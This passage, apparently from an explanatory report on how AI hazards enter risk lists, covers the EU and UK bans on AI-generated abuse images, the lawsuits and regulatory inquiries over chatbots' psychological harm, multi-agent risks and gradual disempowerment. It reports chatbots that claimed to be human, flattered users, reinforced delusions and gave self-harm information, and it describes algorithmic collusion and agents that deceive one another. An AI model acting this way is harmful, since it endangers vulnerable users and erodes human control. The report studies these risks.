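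The British government announced its CSAM offence in February 2025, before the Grok scandal, so the scandal can't have been the origin of the offence. The government relies on the IWF's evidence, including the guides from 2023 and a web page linking to models made to imitate 128 named victims. It does not mention LAION among its reasons. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

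In the EU, the Council and Parliament added the ban to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, after the Commission had left it out of its November 2025 proposal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament adopted the bill on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The sequence suggests that Grok had a large influence, although the legislators referred only to the "widespread use" of such systems.

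The ban has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to generate CSAM, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also prohibits them from marketing systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

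The second situation matters most for general-purpose chatbots. A company can no longer defend itself just by saying that users wrote the prompts. It has a defence if its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably work, even if someone occasionally gets around them. The legislators also protected lawful uses, such as virtual clothes fitting, medical images and artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person.

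The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system to make such images, but the AI Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would therefore have to deal with a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photo.

The EU has banned the tools, with qualifications, even though the Code mentioned CSAM and NCII only as examples and never put them on its mandatory list. The hazard Thiel found, abuse images in training data, has had less attention. The EU's legislators mention "data cleaning" as one possible safeguard among many, and neither the ban nor the British offence requires publishers to search their datasets for abuse images before releasing them.

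Companies that break the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Research for Green members of the European Parliament, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), found that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The first day is too soon to judge the ban, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were stopping the spread of these tools.

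But small sites may remain hard to reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found manipulated images still online for only eight. Much of the harm was on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. The researchers also noted that EU law, unlike the new American and British rules, sets no fixed deadline for removing an image once a victim has found it.

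## How did lawsuits and consumer-protection inquiries bring psychological harm from chatbots onto risk lists?

Thiel could count abuse images because they were already illegal and police and charities kept databases of them. Researchers who worried about chatbots' effects on mental health had no such law or databases. They could not tell from a transcript whether a conversation had made someone ill, and companies could legally build chatbots that people might fall in love with. Bereaved families took the problem to American courts. The first prominent lawsuit was filed in October 2024. Within about a year, New York and California had passed laws on companion chatbots (chatbots built to act as a friend, partner or fictional character), and OpenAI had added two mental-health risks to the tests it runs on new models.

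### Early warnings

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

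Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, included a milder version of this worry in the first edition of their taxonomy in December 2021. They expected people to treat human-like chatbots as human, and so to trust them too much or use them unsafely. According to allegations summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google had similar concerns that year and refused to release its conversational model LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, then left and founded Character.AI.

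Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to act. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, because the app had no real age check and posed risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority relied on privacy law, which let it act quickly but made the emotional risk look like a data-handling problem. It later fined the company €5 million (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

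Weeks after the Italian order, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow stayed anonymous, which left no named family to campaign. In response, Chai added a message that pointed suicidal users to help.

By the summer of 2024 the hazard was on an official list, NIST's generative AI profile. One of the profile's 12 risks, "human-AI configuration", covers people who wrongly treat AI as human, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. In August OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its safety report on GPT-4o, after some early testers used language that suggested they were bonding with the model. But following NIST's profile was voluntary, and OpenAI only promised further study.

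### What a lawsuit adds

A family that sues over a disturbing chatbot conversation has to base its claim on how a company built or sold the product. Two common claims in American product-liability law are design defect, meaning that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and failure to warn, meaning that the company did not tell customers about a danger it knew or should have known about.

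Families have a good reason to sue over a chatbot's design rather than its words, because American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. For example, they rejected claims that a video game had led a player to stab someone and that *Dungeons & Dragons* books had led a player to suicide. But design choices, such as leaving out an age check or programming a chatbot to stutter as if it were nervous, are not ideas.

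Pleading a defect also makes families specify what the company should have done differently. In one case against OpenAI, the family alleged that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A tester or regulator can use a claim like that much more easily than a general complaint that chatbots are bad for teenagers.

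If a judge allows the claim to proceed, the two sides enter discovery, in which each can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. From records that outsiders rarely see for any AI risk, plaintiffs may learn what a company tested, what it found and who decided to release the product anyway.

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case early, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are correct and decides only whether they would be enough to win. A plaintiff who gets past this stage has shown that the law might cover the harm, but not that the harm happened as described.

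### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in February of that year. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell mostly talked to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and he exchanged messages with one moments before he died.

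Several of Garcia's allegations concerned the app's design. She alleged that many of the chatbots insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, and was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. The table shows how she dealt with the main defences.

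| Defence | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The chatbots' output is speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive | The company could rely on its users' rights, but the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage |
| The app is a service, so product-liability law doesn't apply | The app is a product where the claims concern defects in its design, but not where they concern the ideas expressed in it |
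| The company owed Sewell no duty of care | By releasing the app, the company created a foreseeable risk that it could control, so Garcia had alleged a duty |
| Garcia had not shown that she would have heeded a warning | She did not need to allege a history of heeding warnings |
| Google did not make or distribute the app | Garcia had alleged enough for Google to be liable as a supplier of components and for aiding the company |

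The judge dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE, a civil liberties group, objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the constitutional question only a cursory analysis, although courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes the court as "clearly uncomfortable" with the subject and draws attention to the words "at this stage".

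The ruling on products also has a weakness. Judge Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Lawyers could say the same of almost anything a chatbot produces, since its designers could always have blocked it, and the distinction between design and ideas would then exclude very few claims. A higher court might have clarified the distinction, but the case never reached one.

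In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No judge or jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death.

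Garcia had already taken the case to the US Senate in September 2025. She attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss to her testimony as exhibits, and cited interviews with Shazeer (Garcia, 2025). This gave senators a detailed account of the alleged defects and the company's reply, which a witness without a lawsuit would have struggled to provide.

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company had also struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

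### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on how to do it. They sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Their lawyers promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for money (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

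OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, reported by Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

If the figure of 100 is right, either side could use it. The safeguard worked in the sense that it kept producing referrals, but the system also detected a possible emergency more than 100 times and let the conversations continue. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test that checks one reply at a time would miss that problem, so whoever wins, the case gave developers a reason to test whole conversations.

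Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) counted seven new suits against OpenAI that month and raised the possibility of mass litigation. Tech Justice Law represents many of the plaintiffs, including the Raines. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that a single court manage 13 cases together, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

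Raine is among the cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The cases share the question of whether GPT-4o was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Coordinating the cases means that each family doesn't have to fight separately for the same internal records, and it makes a large joint settlement easier to arrange. In October 2026, lawyers filed four more suits and expected them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

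### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. They were Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

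The FTC wanted to know how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement;
- design and approve chatbot characters;
- test for harm before release and monitor for it afterwards;
- protect children, and enforce their own age limits;
- inform users and parents about the risks;
- use or share what people tell the chatbots.

The third question resembles a duty to assess the risk. A company that had never tested its chatbot for psychological harm would have to admit that to a regulator, even though no law had required the test. But the FTC keeps confidential answers private and publishes mostly general findings, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

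At least one company changed its product while the study was under way. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. Its stated reasons included news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. The lawsuits may still have contributed, since a company being sued has a reason not to link a safety measure to the claims against it. According to Nolan, the families' lawyers were wary of the ban because young people who had become dependent on the chatbots would suddenly lose them.

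The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says they concern safety incidents, so they are separate from the study of companion chatbots.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general in the US can sue companies for misleading consumers. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. They were reacting partly to a Reuters report on leaked internal Meta rules that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In December, a similar group wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner the following month.

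Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but each state filed in its own courts. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix summarise it, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states argue that OpenAI knew of the dangers from whistleblowers and others inside the company. They cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

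A state that sues over misleading claims has to show that the company told the public something untrue or misleading about its product. It usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. This also lets the states include other hazards, and their complaints cover bad medical and tax advice and harm to critical thinking. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

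### The new entries

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Suicide and self-harm were already on that list. It also published its first estimates of how often these problems appear in a given week:

- 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent;
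- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first percentage represents about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in method could change the numbers a lot.

This entry is less demanding than one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company has not published a level of emotional reliance at which it would withhold a model, and it can change its standard tests at any time. Lawmakers went further on companion chatbots, as the table shows. The Chinese rules in the table are a draft that the country's internet regulator published on 27 December 2025.

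| | New York | California (SB 243) | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Signed in May 2025, in force since 5 November 2025 | Signed on 13 October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Published for comment in December 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Companies must try to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services | Similar, and companies must publish their procedures and report on them every year from July 2027 | A person must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
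| Reminders | That the user is not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | That the chatbot is AI, if users could be misled. Known minors also get one every three hours, with advice to take a break | That the user is talking to AI, and to take a break after two hours |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater | Government regulators |

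The two American laws are mostly about suicide and users forgetting that they are talking to a machine, the main themes of Garcia's complaint. Neither requires a company to find out whether its chatbot makes adults more isolated. California's legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the bill, withdrew its support. But the legislators kept the right to sue, which Mills notes lets people go to court without waiting for a regulator.

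### How much did the lawsuits cause?

The link is clearest in California. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it with him. The Raine lawsuit came too late to have prompted either SB 243 or New York's law, but it probably made SB 243 harder for the governor to veto.

The Raines' lawsuit very likely affected the timing of OpenAI's response, since OpenAI published its blog post about safeguards on the day they sued and launched parental controls a month later. But OpenAI had written about emotional reliance a year before the lawsuit. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and on 4 August, three weeks before the lawsuit, it admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI would probably have started testing for emotional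 reliance eventually, even without the lawsuit. The seven suits filed in November 2025, several of them about delusions, came too late to explain its decision in October.

The FTC sent its orders 16 days after the Raines sued and four weeks after the Reuters report on Meta. It could have been reacting to either of these or to Garcia's case, which had been public for almost a year.

The EU and China recognised the risk without a comparable wave of family lawsuits in their own courts, though their officials could read about the American cases. The EU's Code of Practice named public mental health as an example in July 2025, and China's TC260 added dependence on human-like AI to its framework that September. China has restricted children's time on video games for years, so its officials had a precedent for treating dependence on software as a public problem. The spread of companion apps probably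 explains why so many bodies named the hazard in 2025. The lawsuits explain more about what American lawmakers and companies did next, particularly their attention to suicide and children.

### How good is the evidence of harm?

A July 2025 Common Sense Media survey, cited by Nolan, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Finding out how many people were harmed is much harder.

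OpenAI's percentages measure how people talk to ChatGPT and don't show how it affects them. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users would have many who are suicidal. If ChatGPT dissuaded some of them, they would still be counted in the 0.15%. Clinicians who reviewed sample replies for OpenAI also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

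Medical records have the same limitation. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. They could count only patients whose clinicians had written about a chatbot, so the true number is probably higher. But these patients were already ill, and some might have gotten worse anyway.

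Experiments can test whether chatbots cause psychological effects, at least milder ones. In a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness might have caused the heavy use. Every participant also used a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare them with people who didn't.

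Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating a cause by varying how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, in trials with more than 3,500 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but became more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in the future. Using AI heavily for the month brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. This is good evidence that a design choice can produce attachment, which is what many of the plaintiffs allege. It doesn't show that attachment leads to psychosis or suicide, and nobody could ethically run a trial to find out.

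Other studies found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, although they measured this over a week at most. In a trial of 210 adults, Heinz and colleagues (2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by about half among depressed people who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Clinical experts helped develop Therabot and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that imitate fictional characters. Among 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% told Maples and colleagues (2024) without prompting that it had stopped them from considering suicide. These are the users' own accounts, as are many of the reports of harm.

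Psychological harm from chatbots was therefore recognized as a risk before there was strong evidence of how common serious harm is or whether chatbots cause it. This hardly matters for the suicide rules, because a suicidal person needs a referral whether or not the chatbot contributed to their state, and a referral has little downside. The missing evidence matters much more for a ban on teenagers' use, because a ban also takes the chatbot away from any teenager it was helping.

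### Who can sue, and whom

A plaintiff has to show an injury, and the families in these cases had unusually strong evidence: a death, a short period of heavy use and a complete record of the conversations. A student who gradually loses the habit of seeing friends has no comparable evidence. The damages would be too small to pay for a lawyer, and the company could blame many other causes. If thousands of people each became slightly lonelier, the total harm could exceed that of the cases now in court, but it would probably never reach court.

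A lawsuit also needs a defendant. Anyone can download an open model, give it the personality of a devoted partner and run it on a home computer, and the model's developer may never know. Even a company that can be sued may run out of money. In American law, bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people whose claims are still undecided are usually paid after secured lenders. That risk made it sensible for Garcia to sue Google as well as Character.AI.

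Families have good reason to settle, because a trial would take years and the company's lawyers would go through their child's private life. But settlements limit what anyone else learns, because documents exchanged in discovery usually stay confidential unless they are filed in open court or presented at trial. After the Garcia settlement, list-makers had a detailed complaint and Judge Conway's ruling on what might count as a defect, but no account of what Character.AI had known that had been tested in court. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling.

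The attorneys general have fewer of these problems, since they need no individual victim and can insist on publishing a settlement's terms. But a company gives them less to challenge if it promises little about safety or publishes little about its own failures. The October complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's estimates of distressed users are the best public figures available, and its competitors may now decide it is safer not to publish theirs.

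## What have dedicated reports and living repositories achieved?

A lawsuit needs an injured person and a company to blame. Some AI hazards involve neither, because the harm comes from several systems interacting while each does what its maker intended. Researchers call these multi-agent risks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with some independence, for instance by trading shares or booking a trip. In February 2025 a group of researchers published a long report on multi-agent risks, and two months later MIT's AI Risk Repository had a new category for them. The report may have prompted the new category, though the EU's experts had already put part of the idea into a draft of the Code of Practice.

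### The multi-agent report

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), 44 authors in all, wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI. They objected that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon be dealing with each other. They left out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single system, which keeps the category separate from most of what was already on risk lists. For example, two agents that each serve their owners faithfully could still end up in a damaging fight because their owners want different things.

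Hammond and colleagues describe three ways a group of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to act together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The setting is artificial, since drivers trained in different countries rarely share a road. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating.

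Conflict means that agents with different goals end up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had language models share resources such as fish in a lake. Each agent gained by taking more, but if they all did, the resource ran out. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, and there is evidence of it from a real market. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that the algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Such algorithms can collude without being told to, because they can learn that high prices are profitable as long as the competitor's algorithm keeps its prices high too. Competition law may be hard to apply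 if no one intended or agreed to the collusion.

The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that the others don't, and may bluff or deceive them;
- network effects, where a small error or change spreads through a whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition rewards bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents keep reacting to each other, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of American share prices in 2010;
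- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, which covers new kinds of attack, such as one that passes from agent to agent.

The evidence for all this was uneven. Of the report's 13 case studies, seven came from earlier research, three were new experiments, and three were historical cases that did not involve modern AI agents. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The report's main contribution was to give list-makers a definition, a set of names and a few memorable examples.

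### How the repository added a category

At the end of 2024, none of the repository's 23 subdomains was for multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025. The initiative added a 24th subdomain, for multi-agent risks, in April 2025.

The team starts by looking for documents that classify AI risks. Its original search, in April 2024, collected 17,288 records from academic databases and expert suggestions. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned which were likely to be relevant, and kept 43. Since then the team has relied on suggestions from experts and the public. Slattery and colleagues report that people suggested 44 documents between May 2024 and March 2025, and that the team accepted 22, including the multi-agent report. A hazard therefore has a better chance of getting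 in if the people who write about it know about the repository, though they must also write in English.

One researcher then copies each risk from the document in its original wording and assigns it to the subdomain that fits best. If some risks don't fit anywhere, the team can reword a category, split it or create a new one. The team revised its scheme this way three times before the 2024 launch. It had started from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, which had no category for technical failures of AI systems, so it added a domain for them after coding the first 100 risks. After the next 100, it added a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems.

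Slattery and colleagues give only this general rule as a reason for new categories. Their appendix describes the three early revisions but not the addition of multi-agent risks. Even so, the Hammond report is very probably why they added them. The repository's description of the new subdomain uses the report's three failure modes and seven risk factors, and repeats the result of the driving experiment. The team found multi-agent risks in only three documents, all added in the April update. One was the Hammond report, and the other two were broad surveys that covered most of the repository's subdomains.

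The team also seems to have made an exception for the report. It normally excludes documents about a single type of risk, but it included this one and coded it only under the subdomain it had just created.

Two months was fast for the repository. In April 2024, Anwar and colleagues published a research agenda on language models that included multi-agent safety failures. The team did not add that agenda until December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). A hazard covered in one part of a long document is easier to overlook than one with its own report.

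| Version | Frameworks included | Risks listed | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| 2, December 2024 | 56 | More than 1,000 | 23 |
| 3, April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4, December 2025 | 74 | More than 1,700 | 24 |

The December 2025 announcement also repeats the older figure of 65 frameworks, but the additions in its version history add up to 74. The team had planned quarterly updates for 2025 but published only two. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its own work still listed the December 2025 release as the latest. By then the team had also built related tools, including a survey of experts on which risks they expected to cause the most severe harm.

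### The EU draft came first

In the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, dated 19 December 2024, the European Commission's experts listed "propensities" of models that could give rise to systemic risks. These included "colluding" with other AI models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Hammond and colleagues describe the same three failures in the multi-agent report, but the published report cannot have been the source because it came out two months after the draft.

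This was a low level of recognition. A company would have had to consider these tendencies when analysing a systemic risk it had already identified, but the list did not include collusion between models as a separate risk. Publishing the report did not change that. The final Code, which appeared five months later, did not include multi-agent risks among the four mandatory risks or the examples to consider.

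Earlier research could explain the draft. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Manheim on how systems with several agents fail, and a 2020 research agenda by Clifton on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI. Anwar and colleagues' agenda is a more likely source because Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, co-wrote it with Hammond and others.

The experts may also have known about the multi-agent report before it came out. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance, was a minor contributor to the report. A report with 44 authors usually circulates in draft for months, and Hammond and colleagues say that earlier agendas on cooperative AI had not covered collusion. It would be a slight coincidence if the Code's experts had chosen the same three failures independently. But all three are standard ideas in economics and game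 theory, and Reuel's role in both projects doesn't prove that anyone shared a draft.

A third possibility is that someone responding to a consultation asked for the entries, but the experts do not mention them when explaining their changes. Whichever explanation is right, the idea reached the EU through a small group of researchers, several of whom worked on more than one of these documents. Counting from publication dates does not capture that kind of influence.

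### Measuring the gap in laws and policies

At a minimum, the new category let researchers count how often official documents mention multi-agent risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the MIT team and CSET used a language model to compare more than 950 documents with the repository's categories. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts. The researchers first tested five models against six human reviewers on six documents.

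The current results come from a snapshot of the archive taken on 23 March 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The five subdomains covered by the fewest documents are multi-agent risks, AI welfare, the devaluation of human effort, environmental harm and the centralisation of power. Security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency get the most coverage.

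The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. The archive consists mostly of American documents in English, the majority from the federal government, and many are only proposals. The model also tends to overrate how well a document covers a risk if the document contains language about governance. That may be why governance failure ranks so high, since almost any law or policy contains such language.

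The low ranking of multi-agent risks is probably more reliable, because a model that scores too generously would be more likely to overstate coverage than to miss it. But the ranking doesn't show that officials are ignoring the problem. A bill about facial recognition wouldn't need to cover collusion between agents, and the archive includes documents from before such agents were in common use. It would be more useful to know how many recent documents about AI agents leave out interactions between them. Six documents is also a small test for a method later used on about a thousand, particularly for a risk that few documents mention.

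### Do officials use repositories?

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, policymakers and companies use its resources, and Bengio's International AI Safety Report cites them. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) lists the repository as a project connected with the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. These sources are reasonable evidence that people in government know about the repository, but neither identifies a rule or company policy that changed because of the repository.

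In the EU's December draft, the experts suggested that the Code could refer to "up-to-date risk registers" that developers would be expected to monitor. The repository would fit that description, but the experts did not name it. They may have consulted it anyway, since people who use a database as a checklist often don't cite it. The repository also had a personal connection to EU policymaking through Risto Uuk, a co-author who worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied on the AI Act for years.

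Influence in the other direction, from official documents to the repository, is easier to show. In December 2024 the team added NIST's generative AI profile, the first version of China's framework and the interim International AI Safety Report, all of which had been published months earlier. Many hazards therefore enter the repository after they have been recognized elsewhere. The repository is still useful to a company or a smaller country that wants to compare its own list with others.

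### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is more official. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on its first full edition, published in January 2025. Unlike the repository, the report's interim version was one of the four documents in the Code drafters' coverage test.

Some of this influence may have come through people who worked on both documents. Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani, three of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code, had helped write the interim report. They would have known its contents whether or not the Code referred to it.

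However, being in the report was not enough to get a risk onto the mandatory list. The 2025 edition covered biased outputs and child sexual abuse material, but the drafters left both off.

Multi-agent risks lacked even this support. The MIT team coded neither the interim International AI Safety Report nor its January 2025 edition as covering them, although it added the January edition in the same update as the new multi-agent category. If the International AI Safety Report had discussed these risks at length, there would have been a stronger case for the EU to treat them as more than a tendency to consider. A repository entry based mainly on one report adds little to that case, because it isn't a second, independent judgement that the risk matters.

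### Uptake since 2025

Researchers have adopted the multi-agent report's vocabulary. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on how to stop language models colluding in simulated markets, uses the report's distinction between failure modes and risk factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate category for multi-agent risks and cites the report's seven factors. This uptake could help multi-agent risks get onto official lists later, because regulators are more willing to require an assessment of a risk once tests for it exist.

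Government bodies have made some progress too. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published that July by Singapore's AI safety institute, comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. One of its principles for testing and deployment is "Multi-Agent Stability". This was 17 months after the multi-agent report, which may have helped. But companies had also begun using agents in large numbers by then, which gave officials a practical reason to think about how agents affect each other.

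## Why do gradual disempowerment and concentration of power rarely appear on official lists?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. In April 2025, another group published a paper on how a few people could use AI to seize power. The EU's Code of Practice now names concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, but official lists have otherwise largely ignored both ideas.

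### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and follow rules, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

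AI could make institutions less dependent on people. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. People will then have less bargaining power. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power.

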